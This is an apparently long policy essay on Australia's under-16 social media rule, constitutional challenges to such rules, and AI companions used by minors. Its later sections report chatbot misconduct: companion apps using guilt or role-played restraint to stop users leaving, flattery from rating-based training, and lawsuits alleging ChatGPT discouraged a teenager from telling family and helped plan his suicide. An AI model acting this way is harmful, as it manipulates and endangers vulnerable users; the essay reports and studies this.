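A poll by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that supports internet restrictions, gives a lower figure. It found that 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who used to have accounts could still use at least one, as Reason (2026) reports. Economists who surveyed 14- and 15-year-olds found that about three quarters were not complying with the minimum age.

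These results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. eSafety's 42.1% is a share of all children from the age of 10, many of whom never had an account. The Molly Rose figure excludes children who never had one. The Newcastle figure of more than 85% counts use with or without an account, and is close to eSafety's 81.5%.

The companies' figures look much more impressive. They had removed access to 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and to more than 310,000 others by early March, according to Biometric Update's *Australian government not posturing with SMMA enforcement efforts*. Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by 6 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

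Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15. eSafety's figures for the ten services add up to about 2.7 million accounts in recent use by these children before the rule and about 2.2 million three months later. This drop of about 0.5 million is around a tenth of the number of accounts the companies removed. The survey counted at most one account per child on each service, and only if the child had used the service in the past four weeks. Most of the other removed accounts were probably abandoned accounts, second accounts, or accounts that children quickly replaced. Some may have belonged to younger children, or to adults whom a company mistook for children.

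A count of removals can even rise because a rule is failing. If a company removes three of a girl's accounts and she opens a fourth, the count rises by three although she is still on the service. Meta's total was about 750,000 in August and had doubled by December. Meta may have got better at finding children, the same children may have kept coming back, or both.

### Waiting for friends to leave

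*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) suggests why teenagers stay on banned services even when they might like to leave. In its survey of 746 Australian teenagers four months after the rule began, most of those under 16 believed their friends were still on the services and gave social reasons for staying. Other teenagers saw those who complied as out of the loop, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Would social media ban for children work here* (2026).

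This fits Bursztyn's earlier finding that American students would pay to have their whole campus leave TikTok or Instagram. A national ban should in principle solve the problem by making everyone leave at once, but only if enough of them comply. *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a summary from BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published the study, reports that young teenagers would consider compliance worthwhile if about two thirds of their peers complied, but only about a quarter did. Below such a threshold, each teenager who leaves has a reason to come back, so compliance may fall further, while above it the same peer pressure would encourage more of them to comply.

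The two-thirds figure comes from a survey, and no group of Australian teenagers is known to have reached it. eSafety's results on social norms are a little more encouraging. Fewer children now think everyone their age is on social media, and the share who think those without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds accounted for some of this change. The rule may therefore do more for children who have not yet joined than for 15-year-olds whose friends already use social media.

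### Wellbeing after three months

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% thought the rule had had no impact on them. Ministers have quoted better results. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* refers to early research in which 30% of children were playing more sport and 27% were sleeping better. These figures mean little without the share who played less sport or slept worse. Most children in eSafety's survey reported little or no change in their offline activities.

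But eSafety's survey could not have detected a realistic effect on wellbeing. Suppose losing all their accounts improves children's wellbeing by 0.2 SD, which is at the optimistic end of earlier research. The share of children with accounts fell by 10.3 percentage points, so the average improvement across all children would be 0.2 × 0.103, or about 0.02 SD.

Surveying the same children twice makes changes easier to detect, because researchers can compare each child's two scores. But with an assumed correlation of 0.6 between the two sets of scores, a sample of 803 can reliably detect only changes of about 0.11 SD or more at the strict 1% significance level that eSafety used. Detecting a change of 0.02 SD would require about 22,000 children, five times eSafety's full sample. The lack of change after three months is therefore not evidence that social media is harmless, or that the rule would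 do nothing if companies enforced it.

### What the evaluation can show

eSafety will follow the children for two years. It scheduled surveys for June and July 2026 and for November and December 2026, and plans the last one for November and December 2027. It will also track some participants' phone use and link the survey answers to school test results and to records of medical care and prescriptions. The final report is due in early 2028, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026). By law, the minister must start an independent review of the rule by 10 December 2027, so the reviewers may begin before they have the final results.

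A larger problem is that the rule applied to every Australian under 16 on the same day, so there is no comparison group of Australians of the same age who were free to keep their accounts. The evaluation can still measure fast changes fairly well, since little else could have made a tenth of children give up their accounts within months. Slow changes in mental health will be much harder to explain. Depression among American teenagers, for example, fell sharply between 2021 and 2024 without any national ban. If Congress had passed one in 2021, the decline would have looked like an effect of the ban in a before-and-after study.

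The share of children with accounts fell from 52.4% to 42.1% between the first and second surveys, but estimating the rule's effect requires a guess about what would have happened without it. The children were several months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts. Without the rule, the share would probably have risen, in which case the rule's effect was larger than the measured fall.

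Teenagers just over the age limit can partly serve as a comparison group. In the Newcastle study, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among 16-year-olds, whom the rule does not cover (Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's ban, youth still use social media daily*). The younger group also cut their time on social media from about 2.5 hours a day to two. Comparing the changes in the two groups, as Braghieri and colleagues did for Facebook's arrival at colleges, would put the rule's effect on daily use at 18 percentage points, twice the 9-point fall among the younger group.

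That is probably too generous. The sample was small, and these figures don't explain why daily use rose so much among 16-year-olds. Barnes's team found little evidence of a substantial immediate fall in use. Sixteen-year-olds are also of limited use for studying slow harm, because they already had years of access. A comparison with them can show the effect of having an account at 15, but not the effect of growing up without one.

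eSafety also plans to compare children who kept their accounts with children who lost them. But the two groups may differ in other ways. A girl whom a face scan takes for 16 may have gone through puberty early, for example, and early puberty is itself linked to depression in girls.

Other countries could provide a better comparison if they adopt similar rules at different times and survey their children in the same way before the rules take effect. Researchers could then look for changes after each start date, as Braghieri and colleagues did.

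### Enforcement

By June 2026, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. That month, the government announced that it would double the maximum fine for systematic breaches to A$99 million (Prime Minister of Australia, *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*). Its bill would also let the regulator demand internal documents, including from app stores and firms that sell age checks (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). The Senate delayed the bill in July (Stan, *Australia's child social media ban is failing. The Senate delayed the fix*, 2026).

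In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that the regulator, eSafety, was using its new evidence-gathering powers to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services. It had not filed the case by 20 October, and the companies say they are complying. The case would test what "reasonable steps" means. The children's reports that nobody had asked their age are useful evidence for eSafety, but the companies can reply that its own guidance did not require them to recheck everyone. The High Court heard challenges to the law in November and is still considering them (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)).

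On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament also passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce foreseeable harms before they occur (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). It covers games and AI chatbots as well as social media, and fines could reach billions of dollars. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Parliament that "the dangers were unforeseen when the digital world was young." His explanation is close to Collingridge's account of why controls come late. The opposition, which had supported the age limit, calls the new law authoritarian and promises to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election.

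### Other countries

Other governments moved toward age limits before seeing Australia's results. In November 2025, before Australia's rule had taken effect, Denmark's government announced a limit of 15 and Malaysia's announced a limit of 16. By the spring of 2026, more than a dozen countries were considering a similar policy, according to *Why Bans Fail*.

- **United Kingdom:** The government had committed itself by May 2026 to restricting children's use of social media whatever its public consultation found, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026).
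- **France:** Parliament approved a ban for under-15s on 21 July 2026, with a start date of 1 September, and the law then went before a court. Legislators had removed the provisions that would have made platforms build age verification systems (PPC Land's *France bans under-15s from social media but cuts age verification clause* (2026)).
- **European Union:** The Commission proposed age limits for the whole bloc in September 2026, as part of the EU KIDS Act.

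## Constitutional challenges to rules based on uncertain evidence

France's Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution, struck down the country's social media ban for under-15s on 14 August 2026, 18 days before it was due to start. American judges have blocked several state laws on children and social media, and Australia's High Court is still considering that country's minimum age.

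Courts usually let a legislature act on a reasonable guess. It can lower a speed limit, for example, without proving how many lives that will save. But if a law limits speech or privacy, the government bears the burden of justifying it in court. When the harm appears slowly, the government may have to defend the law years before anyone has the evidence.

French and Australian judges test social media laws for children for proportionality: a restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, help achieve it, and limit freedom no more than the aim justifies. American judges apply either strict or intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that a law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

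### The French ban

French legislators passed a general ban knowing the constitutional risk. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, which advises the government and parliament on bills, reviewed an early draft. In its *Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026), it accepted that studies had found worrying correlations and that these justified doing something, but it considered a general ban poorly justified for a very large number of services. It proposed banning a list of dangerous services and requiring a parent's permission for all others. In July a speaker for the Senate's side told a joint committee of both chambers that the constitutional risk was "bien réel" (very real), according to the Sénat.

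In *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), the Conseil constitutionnel agreed that parliament may limit children's access to social media to protect them from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud. It did not ask for proof that social media causes depression. Its first objection was that the ban covered almost any platform where people can connect, share content and discover other users, whatever the platform's features or safeguards. Because the exceptions, such as online encyclopaedias and educational directories, were narrow, the ban could apply to hobby and self-help communities, or to networks linked to school activities, even where nobody had established a risk to children.

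The French government's *Observations du Gouvernement* (2026) tried to answer this objection in advance. It argued that no social network is harmless to adolescents, because the legal definition covers only services that help users discover content and other people. ANSES, the French health and safety agency, had reviewed more than 1,000 studies and found that recommendation algorithms amplify dangerous posts. The government's argument is fair for TikTok but weaker for a model railway forum that suggests other threads, since two services can both recommend posts and still expose children to very different risks.

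The government also cited a simulation in which excessive social media use leads to nearly 600,000 extra depressive episodes over the lifetimes of French people born between 1990 and 2012. That is roughly one for every 30 people born in those years, which is what a slow harm might look like. But such a simulation has to assume an effect of social media on depression, so it cannot show whether that effect exists.

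The judges also objected that the ban treated all children under 15 alike and gave parents no power to lift or relax it. The government replied that French contract law already requires a parent's consent to open an account, and that this had not protected children. It compared the ban to age limits on alcohol and tobacco, which apply regardless of what parents think. The comparison holds only if social media is similarly dangerous, which is in dispute.

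The third objection concerned privacy. To keep out under-15s, a service has to ask everyone, including adults, to prove their age. The Conseil constitutionnel held that parliament should have set conditions and limits for these checks. Parliament had left them out because it believed that only the EU could impose duties on platforms. As the French government put it, a member state may set a minimum age but may not tell platforms how to enforce it. EU law therefore stopped parliament from adding the safeguards that the constitution demanded if it was to require age checks.

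President Emmanuel Macron asked the government to rewrite the ban, as Bonk (2026) reported in *France's top court strikes down social media ban for children under 15*. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action* expected EU legislators to continue anyway. An EU law could at least set both the age limit and the rules for checking users' ages.

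The Conseil d'État's proposed list would make it easier to match the ban to the evidence, but the government warned that children would move to services not on the list and that officials would have to keep revising it. A list also favours new services, because nobody has had time to document their harms. The parental permission requirement would reduce this problem if it worked better than it did under COPPA.

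### The Australian challenge

Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech. In 1992 the High Court found an implied freedom of political communication, because voters in a representative democracy must be able to discuss politics. Judges ask whether a law burdens this freedom and, if so, whether it pursues a legitimate purpose by proportionate means (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). The freedom does not cover a teenager's access to non-political content such as dance videos.

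The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, and Reddit, the discussion site, argued their cases before all seven judges on 3 and 4 November 2026. Reddit's lawyer called the minimum age a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government had already conceded that the law burdens political communication (Sinha (2026), in *Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban*), so the argument is mainly about proportionality.

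In Reddit's High Court challenge to Australia's minimum age law, both sides rely on the fact that children can still read many posts without an account. Reddit argues that the law therefore does little to protect them (CADE Project's *Reddit challenges Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act in High Court*). Stephen Lloyd, for the government, argued that the burden on speech is therefore "indirect and modest" (Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026)). He added that the law does not favour any political viewpoint. Each side is partly right about access, since a child without an account cannot post but still sees much of what worries parents.

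The evidence from the law's first year is awkward for the government. Lloyd told the judges that the ban had proven positive effects, but eSafety's survey found little or no change in most children's wellbeing and was too small to detect a realistic improvement. Lloyd also said it was unclear whether children were still on the services because age checks are weak or because companies had failed to use them properly. If the checks cannot work, it is harder to argue that the law helps achieve its aim.

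Past cases suggest the High Court will want some evidence. In 2019 it struck down a New South Wales law that roughly halved the amount campaign groups could spend on elections, because the state could not show why it needed the lower limit. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales, found in its review of the court's 2025 decisions that laws are at risk if a less restrictive alternative is available. Reddit could point to design rules as such an alternative. However, the judges disagree about the implied freedom, and one has questioned whether it is legitimate. On 3 December 2026 the High Court's page for *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia* listed no judgment.

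### The American demand for a causal link

The leading American case is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a 2005 California law banning the sale of violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out games for their content. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could choose between competing studies. Scalia answered that the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

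Justice Scalia also dismissed the measured effects as minuscule, and noted that California's own expert, the psychologist Craig Anderson, had found similar effects from television. Anderson's 2001 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.19 between violent games and aggression. Hancock's figure for social media and depression is 0.13. States now have better evidence than correlations, including the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, but it also shows small effects. A judge who follows Scalia could call a shift of 0.05 SD minuscule even if it put 28,000 more children past the threshold for serious trouble.

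NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has relied on *Brown* in many of its lawsuits against state laws. In 2024 it persuaded a federal judge to block a Utah law that would have required social media services to check users' ages and turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors. The judge found that Utah had not shown a clear causal relationship between social media and poor mental health. The state relied on the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, but the judge pointed out that the advisory's conclusions were more cautious than the claims Utah's lawyers made.

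California modelled its 2022 design code on Britain's Children's Code. It would have required companies to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 a federal appeals court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional, because it forced companies to give opinions on content and pushed them to censor it. A lower court blocked the whole code again in March 2025. The first ruling is a particular problem for regulating slow harms, because risk assessments are one way for a government to get the evidence that judges want. But the appeals court distinguished this requirement from privacy laws that make companies report plain facts, so a duty to disclose figures on night-time use, for example, might survive.

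Rules on features have done better in court when judges regard them as content-neutral. In 2025 the same appeals court let most of California's law on addictive feeds stand, though it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. That November another appeals court allowed Florida to enforce a ban on accounts for under-14s while NetChoice's challenge continued. Florida's law applies only to services with features such as autoplay or infinite scroll, and only if at least a tenth of their daily users under 16 average two hours a day or more. Two of the three judges thought the law would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. The evidence about autoplay was much the same in Utah and Florida, and the cases differed mainly in the legal test the judges applied.

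The Supreme Court had also used intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided six to three in June 2025. The case concerned a Texas law that requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see this material and that the burden on adults is incidental, so Texas did not have to use the least restrictive method. The case does not fit social media well, though defenders of minimum age rules often cite it, because minors have a right to read most of what is on Instagram and *Paxton* left *Brown* in place.

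### What a precautionary case can achieve

If a legislature's evidence were one good natural experiment that found a harm of 0.05 SD, along with several surveys that pointed the same way, its law would probably fail strict scrutiny. Under *Brown*, uncertainty about the harm is a reason to strike the law down, whereas under the precautionary principle it would not justify delay.

A rule based on uncertain evidence would have a reasonable chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, although the government had not shown that China had used TikTok to collect Americans' data. The justices accepted that legislators must sometimes draw inferences "for which complete empirical support may be unavailable". This reasoning is close to a precautionary argument, but judges tend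 to defer more on national security than on children's health.

In France, the same evidence might be enough to justify a rule for the service the researchers studied, if the law also gave parents a say and protected the data used in age checks. France's constitution has included a precautionary principle since 2005, but it applies only to environmental damage, and the Constitutional Council did not mention it in the social media case. In Australia, the outcome may depend less on the size of the harm than on whether a milder rule would work equally well.

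The case for strict judicial review is that legislators have often been wrong about new media. Scalia listed earlier panics over cheap novels, films and comic books. Video games now look like another example, since the link with aggression that California relied on has not held up. If California had won in 2011, its ban might well still be in force, because few politicians gain votes by repealing a law meant to protect children. Children also cannot vote against a law that restricts them, which gives judges more reason to examine it closely.

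Researchers took 18 years to show how Facebook's arrival affected students. A judge who requires proof of a causal link before any rule can take effect in effect makes legislators wait until a product is hard to change. The companies challenging the laws also hold much of the missing evidence, and they can benefit in court from not having published it. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in *Brown*, thought judges should defer to legislators when experts disagree, because judges are poorly placed to choose between studies.

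Breyer's argument is stronger for design rules than for bans. If the science turns out to be wrong, a ban may have kept a teenager out of a political forum or a support group, which is a greater loss than the few extra taps a design rule might add. It therefore seems reasonable to demand much stronger evidence for a ban. The Florida and Utah rulings suggest that American judges do not yet do this consistently.

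### Whether chatbot output is speech

In the United States, a rule for chatbots would face strict scrutiny only if their output counts as protected speech and the rule targets its content. The Supreme Court has not decided whether chatbot output is protected speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered the question in May 2025, when the chatbot company Character Technologies asked her to dismiss a mother's lawsuit over her son's death on free speech grounds. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

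Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does, because companies shape their models' output and users have a right to read it. The users' right may be the stronger ground. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. Peter Salib took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He points out that a model's makers do not choose, or even know, what it will produce in a given conversation, so its output does not express their message.

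In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a social media company expresses itself when it selects posts for a feed according to its own standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that only responds to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that letting an AI tool make such decisions might weaken the link to any human being's right to speak. Her point would apply even more to a chatbot that writes every sentence itself.

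If chatbot output is speech, design will be harder to separate from content for chatbots than for feeds. A law can ban autoplay without restricting any video. But a chatbot's flattery, or its pleas to a lonely user not to log off, consist of words, so a ban on them would restrict what the chatbot says. Limits on late-night notifications or daily hours would be easier to defend. So would a ban on sexual conversations with minors, at least where the material meets the standard in *Paxton*. A state that wanted to stop a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that it loves her might need the causal evidence that California lacked in 2011.

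Other constitutions might permit more regulation. Australia's implied freedom covers political communication, so a rule for romantic chatbots would barely affect it, although a ban on general assistants that discuss elections could. The French decision concerned services for communicating with the public, and a chatbot that holds private conversations may not be one. The privacy objection would still apply, because a company that has to keep children off its chatbot must also check the ages of adults.

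## AI companions and minors

AI companions include apps built for companionship and general assistants that people come to treat as friends. On Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers in 2021, users could invent a character, such as a boyfriend, a therapist or a figure from a television series, and talk to it for as long as they liked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, so a law that covers only companion apps would miss much of this use.

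### How a chatbot creates attachment

A chatbot replies within seconds at any hour, even when a friend might be asleep or annoyed, and has no troubles of its own to discuss. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes how constant availability makes it easy to take a problem to a chatbot first, and how some of these relationships turn into dependence.

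Memory makes separate conversations feel like one relationship. The service saves notes on earlier chats and adds them to the text the model reads before it replies. If a girl mentions a maths exam on Monday, the chatbot can ask on Tuesday how it went. If she moves to another app, she has to start again with a chatbot that has no record of her.

Companies can instruct a model to play a character who loves the user. Chatbots also tend to agree with users, partly because companies train them towards the replies that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. If a 15-year-old is being unfair to her mother, a chatbot trained on such ratings is more likely than a friend to take her side.

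The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps. Five responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or role-played physical restraint, which kept people engaged longer. But the review also mentions a follow-up in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion, so attachment is not inevitable.

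In a randomised trial of simulated warmth, Kirk and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open model to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. They had 2,028 adults each talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. But people felt sadder about ending conversations with the warmer versions, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They liked the chatbot less over time but became more attached to it, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction.

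Moderately warm versions of the chatbot produced the most attachment. People found the model equally engaging, likeable and helpful whether or not it could access past conversations. Simulated affection may therefore matter more than memory, at least in the first month.

### How many minors use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI for companionship range from 12% to 72%, mainly because surveys ask different questions. In 2025, 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Only 33% had used one for social interaction or relationships, according to Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of 1,458 teenagers that autumn, 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation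 and 12% for emotional support or advice.

In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 13% did so at least once a week. That weekly group is about 11% of all children of that age, or roughly 4 million. Most children still preferred people, and only 5% would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, though the share was 14% among those who often felt lonely.

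Many users are younger than 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. Only 11% of teenagers who use AI say they enjoy it a lot, which suggests that few are captivated by it, though many use it mainly for homework.

The figures also vary between countries. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,850 teenagers who had used a chatbot. In Brazil, 34% frequently used one to socialise, compared with 30% in the United States and 13% in France. American boys were more likely than girls to see a chatbot as a potential friend (46% to 33%), whereas concern about social media has focused on girls. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About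 AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October for negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product. At an early stage of the case, Judge Conway declined to accept the company's argument that its chatbots' output was protected speech. The company also argued that its app was not legally a product, but she let the main claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and those of several other families, so no jury tested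 either argument.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from telling his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, that he had a history of suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, several of them about adults. None of these cases had reached trial by the end of 2025.

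Chat logs record exactly what the chatbot wrote to the child, which gives these families evidence that people who sue social media companies rarely have. But the logs cannot establish what the child would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, and some of them would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on the risk.

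These deaths have some connection to slow harm. Setzer had used Character.AI for about ten months and Raine had used ChatGPT for about seven. If the complaints are right, both boys became dependent gradually, and their families learned the extent of it only after the deaths. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which users attached to a chatbot are especially likely to have.

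### Studies of emotional dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reported that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much time to spend, so, as in a survey, lonely people may simply have chatted more.

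The paper's findings about voice and topic changed between versions. The first version reported some effects, but the later one, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reported no significant effects from anything the trial randomised. This is weak evidence of safety. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the sample-size formula used earlier implies that the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, or somewhat smaller ones if the analysis adjusted for starting scores. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so it cannot show how they would have fared without one.

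Kirk and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by recruiting another 1,506 adults who talked to the chatbot only once. Four weeks of regular use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

Two studies from 2026 lasted a year, but neither assigned people at random. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. The association was tiny. Counting only the link through continued use, someone whose use was 1 SD above average at the start scored about 0.03 SD lower on wellbeing a year later.

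Zhang and colleagues' estimates only weakly support their claim that less time with other people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. When they included in-person contact, heavier chatbot use was associated with wellbeing that was 0.02 SD lower through reduced contact and 0.06 SD lower for other reasons. The larger figure was not statistically significant, but it may still be real. They also measured in-person contact only at the second survey, together with wellbeing, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from their friends and turned to chatbots.

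Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. As in the social media surveys, the results depended on the measure. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later change in connection.

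### What is missing for children

None of these studies can show how companions affect children, because all the participants were adults. Their average age in the OpenAI and MIT trial was about 40. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the evidence on young people, warns that findings about adults do not automatically apply to adolescents. A 12-year-old has had decades less practice at friendship than a 40-year-old and is still learning how to settle a quarrel or recover from a rejection. A chatbot that always agrees with her offers little practice at either. The effect on children could therefore be larger than on adults, though it could also be smaller if most children treat the chatbot as a game.

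The evidence on minors comes mostly from one-off surveys and posts on online forums. In a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of children who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it rarely or never. The survey could not establish whether AI use made them lonely. *What Parents Can See* (2026) describes a study of Character.AI's forum on Reddit, where users wrote about creative play that had turned into attachment, and about withdrawal and relapse. Such posts show that some people have this problem, but not how many, because those without it have little reason to post.

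### Benefits for lonely teenagers

AI companions can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports an experiment in which talking to a companion helped about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a second, week-long study, people consistently felt less lonely just after using one.

A chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening but increase it over a year. One of the researchers behind the Character.AI study calls chatbot companionship a "social snack", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. The effect probably depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. It may help a teenager who would otherwise have spent the evening alone, but harm one who would have phoned a friend.

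The benefits may be largest for teenagers who have nobody else to ask. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, and that most of them told no one. Secrecy can be a warning sign, but a gay teenager with hostile parents may have good reason for it. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can verify these reports. Courts and legislators hear much more about deaths that chatbots may have caused, because a death that a chatbot prevents does not lead to a lawsuit.

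### What the companies changed

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, after several weeks of daily time limits, and offered them tools for making stories instead. This created a natural experiment, because 17-year-olds lost their companions while 18-year-olds kept theirs. Surveys of both groups before and after the change could have produced some of the first causal evidence on how companions affect minors.

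Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had never made enough money to cover its computing costs and legal fees, according to Dupré (2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). Its assets included the account details and chat logs of about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories tried to stop the auction (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Jones (2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*) argued that the court should first establish whether the company had any right to collect the data it used to build its models. He quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that anything she shared would stay private.

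In early December, Character.AI said a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and that the sale would not include accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The court still had to approve the sale. The children's chats might have been some of the best evidence on how attachment develops, but the children had not agreed to take part in research.

Other companies kept minors on their services and added controls. In September 2025 OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their children's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if a child seems in acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began to predict users' ages from their behaviour, and it applies the teenage settings when it is unsure of a user's age. Meta announced that month that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had new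 parental controls. Parental controls depend on parents' attention, and 44% of the children in the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely.

### New laws and bills

New York and California passed the first American laws on AI companions in 2025, and Australia's eSafety regulator registered industry codes that cover them. Several bills are before Congress. The sponsor of one, the SAFE KIDS Act, wants to stop chatbots from "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence" (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Senators Kim and Husted proposed another a month later (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

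| Law or bill | Date | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A procedure for responding to suicidal users; regular reminders that the chatbot is not human |
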